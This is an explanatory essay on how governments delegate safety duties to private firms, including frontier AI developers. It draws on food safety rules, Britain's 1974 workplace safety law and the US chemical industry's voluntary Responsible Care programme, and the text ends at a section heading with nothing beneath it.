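# Delegating safety duties to private AI developers, and how firms comply with voluntary obligations

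## How a government hands a safety duty to a firm

Governments use two broad approaches to try to stop businesses from hurting people. They can write detailed orders and send inspectors to enforce them, or they can make a business responsible for preventing the harm and let it work out how. The second approach gives the business a *delegated safety duty*. Meat packers, chemical plants and stockbrokers in the United States have had duties like this for decades. Since 2023 governments have also relied on them for *frontier developers*, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

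Some delegated safety duties are required by law, while others are *voluntary obligations*, which a firm publicly promises to meet although no law requires it to. In both cases, officials mostly set goals, ask for plans and reports, and rely on incentives and the firm's concern for its reputation in place of much direct inspection. A duty may protect the firm's workers, its customers or people with no connection to it, and the firm may not protect all of these groups equally well.

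### Why officials delegate, and what they risk

Governments delegate safety duties mostly because the firm knows more about its own operations than they do. An inspector visits a plant occasionally, while the people who run it know which machine jams and which shift cuts corners. Risks also differ from firm to firm, so a uniform rule tends to cover a few listed behaviours and miss others that matter more, as the legal scholar Bamberger (2006) argues in *Regulation as Delegation*.

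Inspectors are also scarce. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) reports that one US federal rule on hazardous chemicals covered more than 25,000 facilities, and that the Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year.

AI changes quickly, so detailed rules can soon go out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models, and a rule fitted closely to those three would be outdated by now. The paper also argues that many safety practices for frontier AI are still new, that developers are best placed to invent better ones, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information.

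The obvious danger is that the firm's interests differ from the public's. Schuett and colleagues expect market incentives to lead developers to spend too little on safety, especially if each company believes that the winner of the race takes everything. Governments delegate to firms because of their expertise, but this makes the problem worse, because a firm can most easily keep quiet about the hazards that only an expert would spot. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a food company gains little by writing down a hazard that no inspector would have found, particularly if the remedy is expensive.

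Bamberger has a different worry, which applies even when firms act in good faith. Companies run on routines that let many people work together efficiently, but those routines filter out information that seems irrelevant to the firm's main business, sometimes including the information the regulation targets. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud, two professional associations surveyed corporate directors, and 45.9 percent said their organisation had no formal process for identifying risk. Another 17 percent weren't sure. Bamberger compares the firm to a government agency, which fills in the details of vague laws that Congress passes. An agency has to show that its decisions are rational, respond to public goals and can be reviewed by others, but a firm that fills in the same kind of detail usually does not.

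*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) objects that people who list the failings of AI companies still have to show that a government would do better. It also holds that self-regulation sometimes works, especially when ordinary users can see the improvement. That seems fair, but this condition covers only the harms that users notice and care about.

### Three ways to keep *Salmonella* out of chicken

Coglianese and Lazer classify regulation by whether the government intervenes when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results come out. For example, a government that wants less *Salmonella*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, in chicken could intervene at any of these stages in a processing plant.

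*Technology-based* regulation tells firms what means to use. The government might order every plant to install a particular chiller and run it at a particular temperature. An inspector then only has to check the chiller. This works poorly when plants differ, because the same machine may be excessive in one and useless in another. It also gives plants little reason to invent something better.

*Performance-based* regulation prescribes the result. The government might allow *Salmonella* in no more than a given share of a meat plant's samples and let the plant meet that limit however it likes. The US Department of Agriculture sets such standards but can't rely on them alone, because laboratories test a limited number of samples and fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results are back.

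*Management-based* regulation prescribes how a firm must plan for safety. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant draws a flow chart of everything that happens to the meat or poultry after it arrives and lists what could go wrong at each step. It identifies the points where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each. It writes down how often staff will check those limits and what they will do when a reading is outside them. After a bad reading, the plant has to find the cause, keep the affected product off the market and record what it did. The government doesn't choose the limits or approve the plan in advance, but it can later find the plan inadequate.

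Officials can prescribe the result if they can measure it cheaply. They can prescribe the technology if the firms resemble one another and their technology changes little. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for prescribing the planning where neither condition holds. Food safety meets neither condition, because inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria, and the department oversees everything from raw ground beef to meat-topped pizza.

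Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, find both conditions missing in AI. AI systems do very different things, change quickly, and cause harms ranging from car crashes to biased hiring. One of their examples shows how a rule about means can fail. A regulator might ban developers from using race as a variable, but a model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes, which correlate with race, and the ban may even make it harder for a developer to find and correct the problem. They make an exception for narrow tasks such as AI-assisted braking, where the system can take the same test as any other brake.

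Deciding how detailed the planning rules should be is harder. Massachusetts asks firms that use toxic chemicals for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify alternatives, which leaves an inspector little to check. The federal Environmental Protection Agency lists eight situations that a chemical plant's operating procedures must cover, from the initial start-up to equipment inspections. If the rules are detailed enough, the firm loses the flexibility that justified the approach. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the European Union's AI Act, which it argues has over-specified rules on governance and oversight. It adds that the Act's categories cover some systems needlessly and omit others that deserve attention.

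### Writing a plan and following it

A planning rule can require a firm to make a plan, carry it out, or both. Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show why the choice matters. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan. The firm does not know M until it has planned, so it must first estimate the payoff as E(M). Without government penalties, it will plan if E(M) is greater than C, and then carry out the plan if M is greater than zero. The government can add an expected penalty P₁ for not planning and another, P₂, for planning but not carrying out the plan.

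Four situations follow.

- Planning pays and so does following the plan. The government needs no penalty, and voluntary guidelines will do.
- Planning doesn't look worth its cost, but following the plan would pay. The government need only enforce the planning.
- Planning looks worthwhile, but the plan turns out to cost the firm more than it returns. The government has to enforce the follow-through.
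- Neither pays. The government has to enforce both.

Coglianese and Lazer think the last situation is probably the most common, and they count food safety as an example. A chicken plant has some reason to keep its meat clean, but when people fall ill, the contamination is hard to trace to one plant.

Requiring firms only to carry out their own safety plans can backfire, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan as long as planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. This lowers the expected gain by $200,000, to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning. A government that wants to hold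 firms to their plans must therefore also make sure that firms make them, and that outsiders can see how they did so.

When an obligation is purely voluntary, P₁ and P₂ are close to zero, apart from the embarrassment of being caught breaking it. The model predicts that a firm will keep the parts of its promise that benefit it on balance, and it may well publish the other parts without keeping them.

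### Who governs whom

Regulation scholars use the term *responsibilization* for the broader strategy in which a government makes private actors answerable for a public task. Researchers have also applied the term to welfare, migration and crime, often critically, because a government can use the strategy to pass on a problem without passing on any power to solve it. In Canada, for instance, officials who had once held only employers accountable began to issue safety tickets to individual workers.

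A useful way to sort these arrangements comes from *The responsibilization of entrepreneurs in legalized local prostitution in the Netherlands*, van Wijk and Mascini's 2019 study of how The Hague regulates its brothels. They distinguish first between responsible parties that have to govern themselves and those that have to govern someone else. They then distinguish two kinds of state power. *Repressive* power forces and disciplines, and officials tend to use it on people whose motives or abilities they doubt. *Facilitative* power enlists and assists, and suits people whom officials consider willing and capable. Together, the two distinctions give four categories, and AI policy has duties or proposals in each.

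| | Repressive power | Facilitative power |
|---|---|---|
| The firm governs itself | EU law obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. | Governments invite developers to make public safety promises, as the White House did in 2023 and the Seoul summit did in 2024. |
| The firm governs others | Under a proposed rule, companies that rent out computing power would have to check who their customers are. | Officials encourage developers to watch for misuse of their models by users, and to stop it. |

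In 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim outlined a "know-your-customer" scheme for computing power, like the one banks follow. Monitoring misuse is one of nine safety practices that Schuett and colleagues examine. It would move to the repressive column if a law required it.

Governments often give one firm several roles at once. The Hague treated brothel owners both as possible criminals and as partners against traffickers, and van Wijk and Mascini found that this tightened control over both the owners and the sex workers. The same could happen to a chatbot company and its users if the company has to keep its own model safe and also police the people who use it.

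### How much of the state stands behind the duty

Delegated duties also differ in strength, and four grades are worth telling apart.

In the weakest arrangement, a firm makes a public pledge and risks only its reputation if it breaks it. European regulators have published voluntary guidelines for good environmental management, and many firms follow them. Coglianese and Lazer caution that some may do so purely for public relations.

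The word "voluntary" is a poor guide to how much pressure a firm was under, because a pledge backed by a threat looks the same on paper as one made freely. The Hague described its screening interviews for new sex workers as a "service" to brothel owners, and no bylaw required them, but an owner who declined could lose the licence. Threats can also be much vaguer. American AI companies made their voluntary commitments in 2023 after several hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House, and they might reasonably have suspected that refusing would bring on legislation.

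A legal duty to write a safety plan and follow it, like the one on chicken plants, is stronger still. The counterpart for frontier developers is the *safety framework*, a document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California's law SB 53 sets transparency requirements for these frameworks and for reporting incidents. In Europe, a code of practice published in 2025 guides developers on meeting their obligations under the AI Act, including how to assess and reduce the risks of the most advanced models. Some planning laws are weaker, such as the one in Massachusetts that makes firms plan to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them carry out the plan.

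In the strongest form of delegation, a firm exercises power over others on the state's behalf. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how American regulators order large companies to police smaller ones. The Federal Trade Commission sued Google and Amazon to make them monitor other businesses for privacy violations and children's in-app purchases. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP had to audit the companies that operate offshore platforms. These large firms can punish effectively because a supplier or app maker that loses their business may not survive. A hired auditor has less power because its client can hire someone else. But a company that polices others on official orders does so without the public consultation that precedes an ordinary regulation, and Van Loo thinks courts are unlikely to overturn such arrangements.

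Two proposals would bring this level of delegation to AI. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from private regulators, which could impose requirements and collect fines. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a public commission license private bodies to set standards. Developers that chose to be certified by one of these bodies would receive legal protection, which the body could withdraw if they broke the rules. Under both schemes, the private bodies would compete, which may encourage better methods but would also give each body, like an auditor, a reason to go easy on the companies it oversees. To limit this, the 2025 proposal would have the government audit the private bodies and renew their licences.

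### Four things "compliance" can mean

Reports that a firm "complied" can refer to quite different achievements, and each calls for its own evidence.

Studies of voluntary obligations often measure whether a firm published what it promised to publish, because anyone can check this by finding the document and its date.

A firm may have adopted a procedure, such as a testing routine, a training course or a committee with authority to stop a product. The evidence for this is in the firm's records and its staff's accounts, and judging it takes expertise. In 2000–01 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth. It found significant violations at 44 of them, and 42 of those had an incomplete hazard analysis. Government inspectors were always present at these plants and could see whether staff followed a plan, but they generally lacked the training to judge whether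 the plan was any good.

A firm given a safety duty may have changed its conduct. To show this, an observer needs to know what the firm's staff did before and what they do now, including when nobody is watching. Paperwork is weak evidence because the firm writes it. When the Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors, it looked at one product line per visit, and about half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspectors only read the records.

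Finally, fewer people may have come to harm. Showing this takes figures on the harm itself and some idea of what would have happened without the duty. After the planning rule came in, *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Illness from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. These declines are encouraging, but Coglianese and Lazer stress that before-and-after comparisons don't rule out other causes.

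The meat figures also show that the four do not always occur together. Contamination fell although nearly every plant under close review had a defective plan. The opposite also happens, when a firm has all the documents, job titles and committees that a duty calls for but behaves just as it did before. Sociologists of law call this *symbolic compliance*, and an observer who checks only documents and procedures will miss it.

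For frontier AI, there is more evidence about what companies publish than about how they manage risk, and the least about actual harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is too early to assess in detail how the new laws will affect either companies' risk management or harm. Time will make the effect on risk management clearer, but it may not help much with harm, because the worst accidents that people fear from AI are rare, and several years without one could be due to good safety work or to luck.

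### Staff, customers and third parties

Neglecting a safety duty can hurt three groups of people: *staff*, who work for the firm; *customers*, who buy or use what it sells; and *third parties*, who do none of these things. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a third party, a woman who was crossing the road.

American chemical regulation separates two of these classes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires plants to plan against accidents mainly to protect their workers. The Environmental Protection Agency has a very similar rule to protect the public outside the plant, and the two agencies let a plant satisfy both rules with one management system. The chicken plant's duty mainly protects the people who eat the chicken. Economists of accident law make a related distinction. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) treats accidents between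 "sellers and strangers" as a separate case, and his later *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* deals separately with victims who are strangers to a firm and those who are its customers.

A firm that harms its staff or customers eventually bears some of the cost, because staff can quit or hold out for higher pay and customers can buy elsewhere. Third parties neither work for the firm nor buy from it, so preventing their injuries only loses the firm money unless a court, a regulator or public anger would make it pay for the harm.

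The contrast between customers and strangers isn't absolute. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers protect themselves badly when they can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one. A company then has reason to under-invest in their safety too. Some companies also care about strangers or worry about bad press. Microsoft has asked for regulation of facial recognition, which can harm people who never chose to use it.

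Experts appear to accept that the people at risk can't be left to protect themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how much responsibility various groups bear for dealing with each AI risk. Developers of general-purpose models received the highest ratings. Governments, regulators and standards bodies had median ratings of 4 to 5 for most kinds of risk. People affected by AI were the most vulnerable group, but their median responsibility rating was only 2 to 3 for most risks.

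The standard legal remedy for harm to third parties is *liability*, a duty to pay for the damage. Depending on the law, a firm may be liable only if it was careless, or even if it took care. Liability gives the firm a financial reason to avoid harming others, but it works less well when the damage is more than the firm can pay. Schuett and colleagues think the harm from frontier AI could be that large.

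## British workplace law and its duty to people outside the firm

Liability makes a firm pay after it has hurt someone. Since 1974 British law has also made it a crime for an employer to expose people, including those outside the firm, to danger, even if no one is hurt. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act was meant to replace a mass of detailed rules with a few broad duties, and it left employers to decide how to meet them. After more than fifty years in force, there is far more evidence about its effects than about those of any duty on AI developers.

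### Why the Robens committee wanted fewer rules

In 1970 the government asked a committee to review the law on safety at work and to consider whether the public needed more protection from industrial hazards. According to Ashton's *Reflections on Robens* (2022), around 1,000 people a year were dying at work and half a million were being injured. Nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations were in force, and seven inspectorates enforced them. Yet about 8 million workers, almost a third of the workforce, had no statutory protection, according to Sirrs's *Accidents and Apathy*. The rules left out whole types of workplace, such as schools and hospitals.

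The rules were also slow to make and often poorly matched to the risks. A new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. Only one in six of the accidents that factories reported involved a breach of a specific regulation. *Mobilizing risk* (Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of powered saws, which needed several guards even if they were museum exhibits in a fenced-off area. But an inspector could not make a factory fully enclose a mechanically fed saw, even where this would have been cheap and much safer, because no rule required it.

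The committee thought that so much law led people to see safety as a matter of outside rules and stop thinking about it themselves. It called this apathy the most important single reason for accidents. It wanted "a more effectively self-regulating system", in which directors took an interest in safety, firms wrote down their safety policies and managers consulted their workers. Critics have accused the committee of blaming the victims, though it told employers to examine their own attitudes first. The Trades Union Congress initially wanted more inspectors and bigger fines, and warned that standards would fall if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of a general duty. It later joined the employers' federation in urging ministers to legislate quickly.

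The committee may have been too optimistic about what firms do without outside pressure. By 1969, joint safety committees of managers and workers covered nearly 70 percent of the workforce in factories with more than 50 employees. The committee took this as a sign that voluntary effort worked, but Ashton, citing Sirrs, points out that the joint committees had spread after a minister threatened in 1966 to make them compulsory.

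Its chairman, Lord Robens, was a controversial choice. He was running the National Coal Board in 1966 when one of its waste tips slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them schoolchildren. He wrongly blamed natural springs that he said nobody had known about. The dead were third parties. Parliament responded in 1969 with a law about colliery tips, the kind of narrow, backward-looking remedy that the committee later criticised.

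### The duty to staff and the duty to everyone else

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* (1974) requires every employer to protect the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 requires the employer, with the same qualification, to run its business so that it does not expose other people, such as customers, visitors, another firm's workers or passers-by, to risks to their health or safety. The duty to employees is slightly broader because it also covers welfare, such as toilets and washing facilities.

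Both sections require the employer to achieve a result, and neither lists any precautions. A court can find that the employer failed without first deciding which precaution it should have taken. This duty is stricter than requiring a firm to write a safety plan and follow it, as California now does with AI developers, because an employer that follows a poor plan can still be guilty.

*R v EGS Ltd* (2009) shows how far the duty reaches. In 2006 a nine-year-old boy visiting his grandparents' block of flats leaned through a gap beside the electric entrance gates and pressed the exit button. The gates opened and crushed him to death. The company that had fitted the electrics had no dealings with the boy. The trial judge dismissed the charge against it, partly because he thought the company could not have foreseen the danger. The Court of Appeal ruled that he had applied the wrong test. Prosecutors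 had to prove that the company exposed outsiders to a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, but not that it foresaw the risk or caused the death. A button within a child's reach was enough for the trial to go on.

The duty is narrower in practice than the text suggests. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, considers section 3 so broad that it enforces the section selectively, under a published policy. HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* explains that once a job is finished, inspectors generally stay out of disputes about poor workmanship unless it has probably contributed to a death or serious injury. Parliament has also narrowed the duty, which since October 2015 has applied to self-employed people only if regulations list their type of business.

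### How much safety is "reasonably practicable"

The standard comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when a mine roadway collapsed. It favours safety by requiring an employer to reduce a risk unless the cost and effort of doing so would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

To take invented figures, suppose a builder's scaffold will stand over a pavement for a year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that falling debris will kill a passer-by. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing this risk is worth £200. A net that would remove it costs £400, so a builder who weighed costs and benefits evenly would leave it off. Under the Act the builder should almost certainly put it up, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. Closing the street for the year would also remove the risk, but the builder could lawfully refuse if it cost £100,000, or 500 times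 the benefit. The Act gives no exact ratio, so between these extremes the builder has to make a judgment that a court may later reject. The builder must count the full £200 benefit to the passer-by, despite otherwise having little commercial reason to consider it.

Food law doesn't allow this balancing. A British business that sells unsafe food can defend itself only by showing that someone else was at fault or that it made every reasonable check, not by pleading that safety would have cost too much. Demeritt and colleagues attribute the difference partly to politics and markets: consumers can shop around more easily than workers can change jobs, and public outrage about bad food has driven legislation since the nineteenth century. Firms therefore owe a stricter duty to people who buy food than to people who work in a factory or live next to one.

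Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but section 40 of the Act shifts part of that burden. Once they have shown that an employer exposed someone to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal considered this rule in *R v AH Ltd & Anor* (2021), after scalding bath water killed a nursing home resident. The company and one of its directors, who faced up to two years in prison, were awaiting trial. They argued that a jury might convict them while still doubting whether they could have done more.

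The objection is serious, and the judges in an earlier case had accepted that the rule encroaches on the presumption of innocence. They upheld it anyway, and the court followed them. An employer has chosen to go into business and knows what precautions it took, and in the most complicated cases it may be the only party with the relevant expertise. Under the rule, an employer that keeps quiet about what it could have done has no defence, so it cannot gain by withholding what it knows.

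### The Science Museum's cooling towers

A duty to the public is harder to enforce when a danger hasn't yet hurt anyone, because a risk is easier to prove after a death. In the late 1980s inspectors found legionella bacteria in two cooling towers at a building belonging to the Science Museum in London. Legionella causes Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia that people catch by breathing in contaminated droplets, which a cooling tower can release into the open air. Until then, Crown immunity had protected national museums from prosecution. Hansard records the arts minister confirming on 8 November 1989 that the museum was now facing a charge under the 1974 Act.

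Nobody was known to have caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had to show that the public had been in actual danger. In March 1993 the Court of Appeal disagreed and upheld the conviction. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* summarises the ruling as holding that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger. The judges thought a narrower meaning would have made a central part of the Act largely ineffective.

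This matters most for third parties. If prosecutors had needed to prove that the tower made someone ill, they would have had to trace that person's pneumonia to it rather than to any of the city's many other towers. After the ruling, they could act on the tower's condition. Cases in which nobody is hurt still take more work, because prosecutors must identify the risk and show how the firm exposed people to it. Demeritt and colleagues also report some evidence that courts convict more readily and punish more heavily when harm has occurred, although the law requires them to judge the risk.

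In a later case, four employees of a company called Faltec and one local resident did fall ill with Legionnaires' disease. 2 Hare Court (2019), a set of barristers' chambers, reports that the two outbreaks, in 2014 and 2015, came from a capped-off length of pipe in a cooling tower. Faltec pleaded guilty. The same maintenance would have protected all five people. Neighbours are probably safest from hazards like this one, which a firm already has reason to control for its workers' sake, although Faltec failed both groups.

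### Deaths among workers and among the public

The British Safety Council's *HSE at 50* (2025) records 651 deaths at work in 1974, and HSE's *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* (2026) records 126 in the year to March 2026. The figures aren't quite comparable, because until 1981 employers reported only the deaths of employees. On the wider count used since then, deaths have fallen by about three quarters, from 495 in 1981.

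The Act probably helped, but comparisons with earlier decades and other countries give little reason to credit it with most of this decline. Sirrs's figures show that the death rate in factories also fell by about three quarters between the first decade of the century and the 1960s, under the old rules. Britain's improvement in fatal injuries since then is similar to that of most comparable industrial countries, according to *Reflections on Robens*, though its non-fatal injuries have fallen somewhat faster than most. A good part of the fall in injuries came from the shift towards service jobs, because offices are safer than foundries.

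Accidents also account for only a small part of the harm from work. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) puts deaths from lung disease and cancer due to past exposures at work at around 13,000 a year. Many of these people breathed in asbestos or other dust decades ago, so their deaths are weak evidence of how well firms comply today.

Work-related accidents killed 104 members of the public in 2025/26, eight more than the year before. The number fell to 63 during the pandemic and has since returned to its earlier level, while deaths among workers are at their lowest outside the pandemic years. This is weak evidence that firms take less care of outsiders. HSE's figure for the public includes anyone who was not at work, so it counts train passengers, who are customers, along with strangers walking past a building site. Thirty-two of the 104 died on the railways.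 A fair comparison would also need a death rate, and it is hard to estimate how many people come close to someone else's work in a year.

Responsibility for people outside the firm is also more divided among regulators. HSE is the enforcing authority for about 90 percent of worker deaths but only about half of deaths among the public, according to its *Statistical count of in-year work-related deaths* (2026). Local authorities and the rail regulator deal with most of the others.

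A self-employed roofer working on a company's site relies on that company's section 3 duty, because section 2 covers only employees. Over the past five years, self-employed people have been killed at work at around three times the rate of employees. They are more common in dangerous industries such as farming and construction, but the gap generally persists within each industry. Firms may take less care of people they don't employ, or people working alone may take more risks.

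There is less evidence on how a firm's size matters. The Robens committee found the practices it admired mostly in large companies, such as Esso and British Leyland. One firm it visited paid new staff a bonus for passing a safety test and held monthly safety meetings in every department, and its accident rate was about a fifth of its industry's. The Act requires firms with five or more employees to have a written safety policy, and Ashton notes that people have argued ever since about whether these policies help small firms. Owners of small workshops might have preferred a list of specific requirements, since they are less able than large companies to hire specialists to work out what a broad duty requires.

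### Fewer inspections, and the charge of retreat

The Act was meant to work alongside inspections, but the Hampton report, a 2005 government review, recommended more advice and fewer inspections, with those focused on the riskiest firms. *Investing in Implementation* (Kringen, 2019) recounts how Britain then cut enforcement substantially. Worker deaths continued to fall, from 217 in 2005/06 to 126 twenty years later, though HSE finds that the decline in the death rate has slowed recently. Neither trend shows the effect of the cuts, because so much else changed over the same period.

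The effect could well be slow to appear. Almond and Gray (2017), in *Frontline safety*, point out that most of what firms do to comply happens when no inspector is there, and that visits tend to have little influence beyond the managers who deal with the regulator. Kringen, drawing on the criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte, argues that a regulator needs inspections to learn which firms are dangerous, so if it stops visiting most firms, it will gradually lose the ability to choose the right ones to inspect.

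Tombs and Whyte, among others, also see the whole approach as a retreat by the state. In their view it gave later governments a blueprint for deregulation, because self-regulation depends on every partner doing its part and collapses if ministers cut the regulator's budget. Other critics reject the committee's belief that employers and workers naturally want the same thing on safety. Sirrs quotes Patrick Kinnersly, who in 1973 called this "a dangerous myth". The future Labour leader Neil Kinnock joked that the committee was promising more safety from less law, though he later helped the bill through Parliament.

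Demeritt and colleagues reply that the Act's history doesn't support this complaint. The Act was passed when governments, unions and employers ran much of economic policy together, well before the free-market reforms of the 1980s. It created a powerful new regulator and extended protection to millions of workers who had had none. When later ministers tried to deregulate, official reviews found that both business and unions still wanted the Act. Demeritt and colleagues seem right about the Act's origins, but they don't answer the complaint about what governments did with it afterwards. They also say little about third parties. Employers and unions had seats on the commission that oversaw the regulator, while people who lived near a factory had no comparable organisation to bargain for them.

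Norway offers better evidence that a state can delegate safety duties to firms and still inspect them. Its safety laws set goals for dealing with particular hazards, and its "internal control" rules, a form of management-based regulation, require each firm to run a system for meeting those goals. Inspectors can then check the system as well as the workplace. Kringen finds that state inspection did not fall after these reforms and appears to have grown. Norwegian officials treated firms' own controls as a way to make inspection work better, and they ranked firms by risk to direct growing resources, not to justify cuts. Kringen attributes this to the country's wealth and its ambitious welfare state, which other governments may not be able to copy.

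Kringen is a Norwegian safety official, and some of the people who designed the reforms commented on his drafts. He mainly measures the resources the state put into inspection and enforcement. This shows that Norway kept monitoring its firms, but not whether fewer people were hurt.

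## The chemical industry's voluntary safety programme and compulsory pollution planning

British employers have a legal duty to protect people outside the firm. In 1989 American chemical companies voluntarily made a similar promise under a programme called Responsible Care. Larger chemical plants in the United States must report their toxic emissions to the government every year, whether or not they belong to the programme. Economists could therefore compare the emissions of firms that joined with those of firms that didn't, which is rarely possible with safety promises.

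### What the industry promised after Bhopal

In 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people, most of them nearby residents. The chemical industry's reputation in the United States was already poor and grew worse. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Polls showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

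The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded with Responsible Care and required all its members to join. Nash, a researcher on industry codes, finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider dangerous or untrustworthy. The threat of legislation may also have mattered. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the association designed the programme at about the time Congress was debating a law on chemical accidents.

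Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. One code dealt with employees' health and safety, two with suppliers and customers, and the other three with process safety, pollution, and emergency planning with the surrounding community.

The codes listed practices for managers to follow but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could meet it by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the report, but nobody outside the firm had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently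 ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote.

### Free-riding on a shared reputation

When companies in an industry share a reputation, each benefits if the others behave well but can save money by leaving the effort to them, which economists call free-riding. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes two related problems: badly run firms may join a programme to hide among better ones, and any firm may make less effort once it has joined.

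Chemical companies seem to share a reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one company did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had a body to regulate itself. That harm would shrink whether companies had become safer or had only persuaded people that they were, so the second finding doesn't show that safety improved.

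The comparison with a fishery is imperfect because overfishing eventually leaves fishermen with nothing to catch, whereas pollution hurts a chemical company's reputation only if people notice it and object. King and Lenox argue that a trade association can therefore protect its members by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution. Membership also gives a company some protection after an accident, because it can say that it was following the industry's accepted practice.

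Some companies may still find it worthwhile to do more than their share. DuPont, for example, was so large and well known that it stood to lose a great deal from the industry's bad reputation, whatever smaller firms did. In 1990 the members were larger and better known than other chemical companies. They also polluted more than other firms of similar size in the same lines of business, which suggests that some joined because they needed to protect their reputations or needed help reducing pollution.

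### Members cut their pollution no faster than other firms

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox took emissions figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each firm by how far its plants were above or below that level.

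Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' after the programme began. The gap was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method, based on how each firm changed when it joined or left. Few firms joined or left, so there was little data for that method.

A second comparison was less favourable to the programme. Non-members cut their total emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points. This difference remained significant under the stricter method. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing public attention to the firms outside it. Emissions from the whole industry fell by almost half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report progress even if it had done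 no better than non-members.

The comparison is weakened because firms chose whether to join. If companies that expected to struggle with pollution were keener to join, members' slow progress might reflect the kind of firm that joined rather than the effect of the programme. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

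Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to deal with the first problem by looking at a firm's other plants. They give the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow has to make that improvement anyway, so joining Responsible Care costs it less. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, though the pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change how much that plant pollutes. If the Louisiana plant's emissions then diverge from those of similar plants outside the programme, membership is a more likely cause. The method assumes that Dow learns nothing in New Jersey that makes cleaning up in Louisiana much cheaper.

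This early version of their study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership had no statistically significant effect on pollution per employee. The likely effect ranged from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, and some versions of the model showed a rise of 7 to 9 percent. Their final analysis, published in 2013, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of cuts.

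The exact figure depends on the sample and the model, so it is not reliable. But King and Lenox, using different methods, also found no sign that members reduced pollution faster than other firms. The early version found that members did no worse at plants in poor areas than elsewhere. It also found that the programme's effect was better at plants that had been heavy polluters, perhaps because other members put pressure on them or showed them better methods.

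### Members had fewer serious accidents

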